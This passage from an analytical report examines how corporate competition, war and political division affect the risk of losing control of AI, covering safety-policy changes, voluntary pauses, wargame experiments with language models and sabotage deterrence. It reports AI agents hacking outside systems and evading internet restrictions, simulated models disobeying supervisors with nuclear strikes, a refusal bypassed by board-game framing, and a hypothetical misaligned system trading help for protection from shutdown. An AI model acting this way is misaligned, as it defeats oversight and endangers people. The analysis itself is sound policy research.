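Anthropic also gives reasons unrelated to competitors. It writes that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model has become dangerous. It had loosened the policy before on similar grounds. In October 2024 it extended one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to cover sophisticated insiders, because it thought the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Both changes also reduced its workload, which would explain them about as well as the stated reasons do.

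The February rewrite also added some duties. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and it aims to have outsiders review them. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and it judges its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to look for ways around its filters against biological weapons.

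Despite these additions, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The blogger calls the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety rules, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules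 after the attack on Hugging Face, so the wording may have changed since.

The reasoning behind such a clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone build a weapon, an attacker can use that model whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own filters prevent less harm. But each misaligned system that a company runs adds to the chance that one will escape control.

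In an invented example, a rival's careless system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI's has a 2% chance with safeguards and a 10% chance without them. If the two chances are independent, the total risk is 11.8% if OpenAI keeps its safeguards and 19% if it drops them. OpenAI's condition about the overall risk should rule out such an adjustment, but OpenAI itself would estimate the risk.

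Anthropic's current policy also makes its firmest promises depend on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
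| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these situations covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the case people usually mean when they talk about a race. For that case, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking as much care as its lead allows.

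Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive developer could release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of supplying that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

The definition of a highly capable model also matters. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed, or at least clarified, part of it, the threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays steady with them, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic explains that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. It does not mention competitors, and the threshold had been difficult to define from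 the beginning.

Anthropic's policy also gives a rough measure of how much competition might reduce safety, because it lists the company's own plans beside what the company thinks the whole industry should do. One row covers models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks developers of such models would probably need security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, at about the fourth level of a RAND scale. The company itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share with policymakers what it learns about likely threats.

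Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the stricter measures "unilaterally and unconditionally". Competition is probably part of the reason, but some of the measures would be expensive or technically difficult even for a developer without rivals.

Companies can also have legal reasons to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company wrote a separate framework for legal compliance that is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding rules on models it uses internally. OpenAI also has a separate document for its duties under Californian and European law. A company takes a risk when it makes a promise that a regulator can enforce, even if it has no competitors.

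### Shorter reviews and ignored warnings

Changes in practice are harder to trace than changes in policy. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company that wants to release a model before its rivals has an obvious reason to shorten reviews. But OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, which may check for the same problems in less time. We would need to know how many dangerous flaws the shorter reviews missed that the longer ones would have caught to tell whether the reviews had become weaker.

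In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the story appeared during a speech by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at an event where the company presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The timing of the event does not show why executives had dismissed the warnings months earlier. Commercial ambition is one possible reason, but managers also ignore warnings because they misunderstand them or have heard too many false alarms.

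### Developers that slowed down

Despite competition, developers sometimes stop work that their rivals are continuing, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

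OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set in internal tests.

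These decisions are good evidence that visible danger can outweigh competition for weeks at a time. They are weaker evidence that the companies are generally cautious, because both acted after their models had attacked outside systems. Any company might stop a product that could expose it to lawsuits or drive away customers. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not cut off its funding.

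In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear a far worse one by more capable agents. He argues that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* has the same goal.

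He names "commercial incentives" as the cause of a race to the bottom, and he proposes three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

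Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and OpenAI followed. The second step needs government support because some of the agreements would be legally difficult, presumably under antitrust law.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but finds that neither Anthropic nor a second company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Competition weakens the safeguard fairly directly here, because evaluators are most useful when they can see how a company trains its models, which is also what the company least wants its rivals to learn.

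### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next leading model. The company delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would affect customers sooner than a delay in training.

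Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. If so, this is the best example so far of a leading developer slowing down before something went wrong. Anthropic had given up its obligation to pause in February, yet nine months later it did more than its policy clearly required. But the company could end a voluntary delay as easily as start one, and no rule would have required it to delay if a competitor had just released a much better model.

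The delay may also have been good for business. Anthropic had recently listed its shares on the stock market, and they were up 8% as the news came out, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. Investors could have been reacting to other news that day, but the rise suggests that they did not expect the six-week delay to ruin the company.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model for research on the abilities of the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. This difference resembles the gap between the two sets of measures in Anthropic's policy. The company may be willing to wait longer if its competitors have to wait too, but it could also be using the 14 days as a trial before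 it tries a longer period.

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to slowing down. Eleven days before the announcement, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, accuse the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. Calvin's list includes computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei replied by listing choices he thinks show restraint, including delaying Anthropic's Mythos model, applying strict filters on biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can spend more on safety and on speed at the same time.

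More broadly, Amodei claims that competition can improve safety. Anthropic instructs new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". thezvi likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise such practices mainly to get hired, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to applicants.

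A more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have much influence, which pushes its rivals to speed up. Amodei acknowledges this tension. According to thezvi, Anthropic commented in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei writes in his November essay that a company can lead by example to some extent without being ahead. If he is right, the need to influence others is a weaker excuse for speed than Anthropic suggested.

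He attributes companies' neglect of safety to commercial pressure and treats rivalry with China as a limit on how far American companies should slow down. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he expects that democracies could slow down somewhat without losing their lead.

### The White House Accord

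On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on how companies should control their models. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

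Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of controls to which the companies committed themselves:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
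4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, and it does not require them to stop if an auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not create a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks,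 who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord could still reduce competitive pressure a little. An audit takes time and money, and a company is more likely to agree to one if its main rivals have promised to do the same. But the signatories say their main problem is the fear of falling behind, and shared audits don't address that, because a developer can comply fully and still train its next model as quickly as it can.

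### What would show that competition was the cause?

Safeguards have weakened at companies that face competition, and executives have blamed competition for it. This suggests that competition is the cause, but executives have an interest in saying so because it makes their choice look unavoidable. A company that dropped an expensive promise just to save money would also have good reason to blame its rivals.

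Comparing companies that faced different amounts of pressure would provide better evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's surprise release threatens one developer but not a second, which sells to different customers. The threatened developer then cuts its safety testing from 60 days to 30. Over the same period, the second cuts its testing from 60 days to 45 because automated tests have become faster. If both would have made the same cut without the rival's release, competition explains 15 of the 30 days that the threatened developer cut. Researchers would still have to check whether the shorter tests missed dangerous flaws more often.

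This comparison is hard to make with the real companies because there are only a few leading developers, they sell similar products, and a major release puts pressure on all of them at once. Each also measures safety in its own way. Outsiders' comparisons can be informal opinions rather than systematic ratings. The blogger thezvi, for example, finds the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, revealing and often embarrassing to the companies, but doubts that xAI or Meta would find it hard to evade a legal duty to publish them.

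If it is roughly right, competition cannot be the whole explanation, because these companies share a market and still behave differently. Their leaders' beliefs and their staff's habits must matter too. The differences could also reflect unequal competitive pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that is behind has to drop more precautions than the developer in front to have any chance of winning.

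Internal records would be better evidence than published policies. A message cancelling a test to release a model before a named competitor would be strong evidence that competition caused that decision, and would show whether the competitor was American or Chinese. Evaluators embedded in companies might see such messages if the companies let them.

A law that applied to every American developer would provide another test. If companies accepted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days once their competitors had to observe it too, competition had probably kept them from waiting before. If they fought the law or looked for ways around it, they may never have wanted to wait. If a company accepted the rule but demanded an exemption whenever a Chinese model came close to matching its own, that would be the best evidence yet that rivalry between states, and not only between companies, was weakening its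 safeguards.

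## Could a crisis or war between great powers lead to loss of control?

Competition can weaken safeguards in peacetime, but a crisis or war could change how states build and use AI much faster. A war that involves AI ends in loss of control only if it leaves behind powerful AI systems that humans cannot control. If two states destroyed each other with nuclear weapons that humans had chosen to launch, that would be a catastrophe but not a loss of control, and the survivors might have no advanced AI left.

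The risk that war adds can be written as:

added risk = chance of war × (chance of losing control if there is a war − chance if there is not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of war is 10%, and that war would raise the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 40%. The possibility of war then adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of losing control. If war instead destroyed so many chip factories that the chance fell to 10%, it would subtract 1 point, though the war itself would be terrible. A crisis that ends peacefully can also affect the risk, because the changes states make while preparing to fight may outlast it.

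### How a crisis could weaken human control

Military AI is useful partly because it is fast, but that speed leaves people less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would lead states to automate nuclear decisions, and they think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to do so.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But these promises concern the decision itself, and AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach the person making it. A president who has ten minutes to choose from a list written by an AI system has little practical control, even if the final decision is formally theirs.

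The only historical precedent for automated launch is the Soviet "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union built the system in the 1980s because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a response. Leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it could pass on the authority to retaliate, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

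Fear of a first strike pushed the Soviet government most of the way to automated launch without any advanced AI. Its system, Dead Hand, may also have had a calming effect, since leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But Dead Hand followed a few fixed conditions that its engineers could check. A modern AI system would be harder to check because its behaviour comes from training.

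People who delegate decisions to AI keep control as long as they can take those decisions back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect taking them back to become too dangerous for governments, because an army without AI would be outmatched. A crisis makes this worse, because commanders will be reluctant to switch off a targeting system while the enemy is mobilising.

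War can also lead officials to use systems that they would reject in peacetime. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit. If several states took such a risk, the total risk would be higher.

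The warning is a prediction about officials, supported mainly by an analogy with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". It does not show that any government has made such a calculation. The physicists could at least estimate the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but nobody can reliably calculate the risk of losing control of AI. Officials might therefore accept a double-digit risk while believing it was much smaller.

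Hendrycks and colleagues most fear a gamble on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think an all-out recursion would probably lead to loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards.

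If militaries hastily use systems more like today's, the result is more likely to be an ordinary disaster, such as an attack on the wrong target, than a loss of control. In a war, enemies would also try to manipulate these systems in ways that peacetime tests may not reproduce. Whether such a failure became a loss of control would depend on the system's ability to spread or resist being switched off.

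A crisis would also threaten existing cooperation on safety. The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents works only if officials on both sides are willing to use it and believe what they hear. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese military networks during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might assume Washington had ordered the attack, and Washington might not yet know the agents were responsible. An eight-day delay like OpenAI's in July would have taken up most of the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days.

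The victim might never find out who was behind such an attack. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. It might also be impossible to say who was responsible for a swarm of agents with no clear operator.

A misaligned system might exploit a war by bargaining with the states involved. It could offer the losing side better weapons or intelligence in return for computing power, or for protection from people who want to shut it down, and a desperate government might agree. No case of this is known, and the scenario requires far more capable systems than today's.

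A state that is losing a war could accept a risk of losing control of AI that it would refuse in peacetime. In an invented example, a state values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and loss of control at −100. Fighting alone, it has a 20% chance of winning, so its prospects are worth 20. With an AI system's help, it would have a 70% chance of victory, a 10% chance of defeat and a 20% chance of losing control. Those prospects are worth 50, so it accepts the help. If it were at peace and valued its position at 80, it would refuse. This is the most literal version of Harari's warning that humans who fight among themselves will be easy prey for AI.

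### What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have placed language models in simulated crises to see what the models decide or recommend. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play military or foreign-policy leaders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

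Those models are now long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.
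4. Both actions took effect at the same time. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the highest levels the models reached, with Payne's percentages converted into numbers of games. A game in which a model played itself counts twice.

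| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The first column probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because a model that went straight to threatening a strategic attack would also count as having passed the tactical level. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had already chosen extreme measures. Those two games illustrate a familiar danger in real crises, that a small error matters much more when both sides are already close to all-out war.

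None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. This result is relevant to an AI race because a government that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence would also face a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

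Other experiments suggest that the setting matters at least as much as the model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country on a single decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike that would guarantee victory over a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the countries and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

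GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long contest with a nuclear-armed rival | Reached at least that level in 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent | One move, with victory guaranteed and no retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on the situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in each crisis | Under 2% of answers |

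The length of the games explains part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 decisions. A model with a 2% chance of choosing to use nuclear weapons at each decision would have a 28% chance of doing so at least once in a game of that length. The rest of the difference must come from the situations, the options and the instructions.

Small changes to a model's instructions can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched one in 40% of Touchent's runs. That rose to 93% when he told it to do all its reasoning in English, but was 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. He presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so his experiment bypassed one of their safeguards.

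The models often gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of Jensen and colleagues' questions about escalation. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea but 10% for the United States, though some of that difference could be appropriate because countries have different nuclear policies.

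None of these experiments can predict what a model would do inside a real command system, with other instructions, other software and officers checking its work. They also do not show that AI is more reckless than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another as often as the models gave inconsistent answers. Lamparth and colleagues included national-security experts in an earlier US–China war game and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts.

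The experiments do show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. That is a strong reason not to give a model authority over weapons, and a reason to be careful with its advice. But a model that attacks when told to win may be doing what it was asked to do, which would not be loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. This is closer to loss of control, although a model that disobeys in a game might not do so in reality.

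### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

A war could make loss of control more likely, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of one could make it less likely. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war.

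If a state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether or not it succeeds in controlling it. If it fails, everyone may die. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
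2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position because large data centres are so vulnerable. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They suggest that states keep the standoff stable by explaining in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements, and do not expect it to last for decades.

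If MAIM worked, rivalry would slow the development of superintelligence. Some people who blame the technology itself have also proposed using force. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His proposal begins with an agreement, whereas MAIM is meant to work between states that do not trust each other enough to make one.

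### Objections to MAIM

The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if both sides know what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a state could approach superintelligence without taking any step that seemed worth a war. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this stage to last months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

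David Abecassis doubts this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He notes that some people expect the final stage to go too fast for rivals to respond. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge it from a distance. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is only credible if states can already see when to carry it out. He would draw the line much earlier, for example at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

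It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Role-playing exercises about an AI race offer a little evidence on this. In the exercises that Abecassis calls *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides have often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits that his sample was small.

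Role-play with people can reveal moves that a formal model leaves out and show how easily players misread one another. It is much weaker evidence of whether sabotage would work, because the organisers decide how much damage an attack does. Players also risk nothing when they start a war. A result would be more convincing if it recurred with different organisers, different rules and experienced officials.

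Even partial sabotage might slow AI development enough to allow more safety research. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work, and sabotage destroys half of each month's progress. The project then takes 24 months. If the same happens to its rival, both have an extra year for safety research without a treaty. However, they may have to spend that year repairing damage and hiding their work, and a developer that fears spies is unlikely to welcome outside evaluators. Secretly corrupting a model could also make its behaviour less predictable, increasing the risk of loss of control.

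The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that attacking an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue. If the United States expected China to back down, China's threat of sabotage would not deter it.

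A simple calculation shows when a preventive attack would look worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, *f* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* the loss from being dominated and *W* the expected cost of retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if:

*p* × *f* × *L* > *W*

With invented values of 100 for *L* and 30 for *W*, a state whose attack has a 50% chance of success would attack if *p* were above 60%. If the attack had only a 20% chance of success, the state would not attack even if it were certain its rival was about to win. Doubts about whether sabotage works therefore make MAIM a weaker deterrent, but they also make a preventive war less likely.

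Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both went on to build large arsenals. The prospect of a powerful rival can therefore prompt calls for an attack, but it does not always lead to one.

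Defenders of MAIM have answered several of these objections. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to the doubt that governments would see the danger in time by arguing that national security officials will understand what is at stake. It says an intelligence recursion would alarm even allies, because they too would suffer if nobody could control the result. It adds that Russia, for example, would hardly trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

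Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the United States and China may stay close in AI, in which case neither would need to fear the other having a decisive advantage. A commenter on their article agrees that a small gap would reduce the incentive to attack. But if progress accelerated sharply, a lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability. The commenter also suggests that stealing a rival's model is a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

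These replies make it more plausible that governments would consider sabotage, but they do not show that sabotage would stop a determined state. MAIM seems most promising while frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres that rivals can find and damage. It would be less reliable if developers could train equally capable systems on chips scattered across many sites.

### Reasons to expect less instability

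Many of these dangers depend on the belief that superintelligence could overturn nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist, rejects that belief in a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all its weapons at once, with no way to rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Fearon therefore thinks even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

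If governments accepted this argument, they would have less reason to race and less reason to attack a rival that was ahead. Fearon is more worried that AGI could help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the other side values, usually its people and cities. It could stop one state from conquering another without stopping a misaligned system that had no territory or population to protect.

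Governments may also not accept Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. They might attack just because they wrongly believe a rival will soon be able to disarm them. Mueller suggests discouraging this by protecting AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance through openness and shared technology. The first two might make a rival more suspicious, and it is hard to retaliate against an unidentified attacker.

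Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, sees the danger in the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would shorten this period and give governments a more accurate picture of one another. Once AGI arrived, it could help them predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues almost the opposite in the same collection. He thinks fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners, and the consequences will become more serious as AI becomes more capable. His objection is particularly strong for loss of control, because getting through the uncertain period quickly might prevent a war but would also leave less time to learn how to control AGI. Openness could reduce the uncertainty without shortening that time, so Kreps's case for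 openness is stronger than her case for speed.

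## Does political division at home make loss of control more likely?

A government that wants to restrain AI developers, or to keep an agreement with a rival, needs enough support at home to do it. Political division could make loss of control more likely in four ways:

- Parties block each other's safeguards.
- A new government cancels the safeguards and agreements of the last one, so other states stop relying on them.
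- Voters accept or reject warnings about AI according to which party gives them.
- AI systems that are good at persuasion make it harder for people to agree on facts.

Researchers have useful evidence about each of these, but most of it comes from outside AI policy. Its connection to loss of control is usually an inference.

### Deadlock in Congress

In the United States, a bill needs a majority in both chambers of Congress, usually 60 of 100 Senate votes to end debate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. When the parties are far apart, few bills get through. *Polarization and US foreign policy* (Friedrichs and Tama, 2022) reviews research linking polarization to gridlock and fewer new policies. It also reports that polarization shifts power to the president, because lawmakers who can't form broad coalitions can't pass laws that constrain him. Deadlock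 can therefore stop a law requiring safety audits while leaving the president free to relax export controls or speed up military AI.

The longest-running American dispute over AI rules is about preemption, meaning a federal law that stops the states from making their own. Technology companies want it because they fear having to follow 50 different sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and cutting off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. Although the parties agreed almost unanimously in the July vote, Congress passed no safety rules of its own.

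Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a proposal made in June 2026 by two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and let in independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The proposal comes closer to addressing loss of control than most AI legislation, because the plans would have to cover harmful actions that a model takes without meaningful human oversight, if these could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

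Much of the opposition to broad preemption had little to do with party. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États américains* (2026) reports that 36 state attorneys general had signed a joint statement against it, more than either party had. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, but Congress had not passed it by September, when alarm about the summer's incidents peaked.

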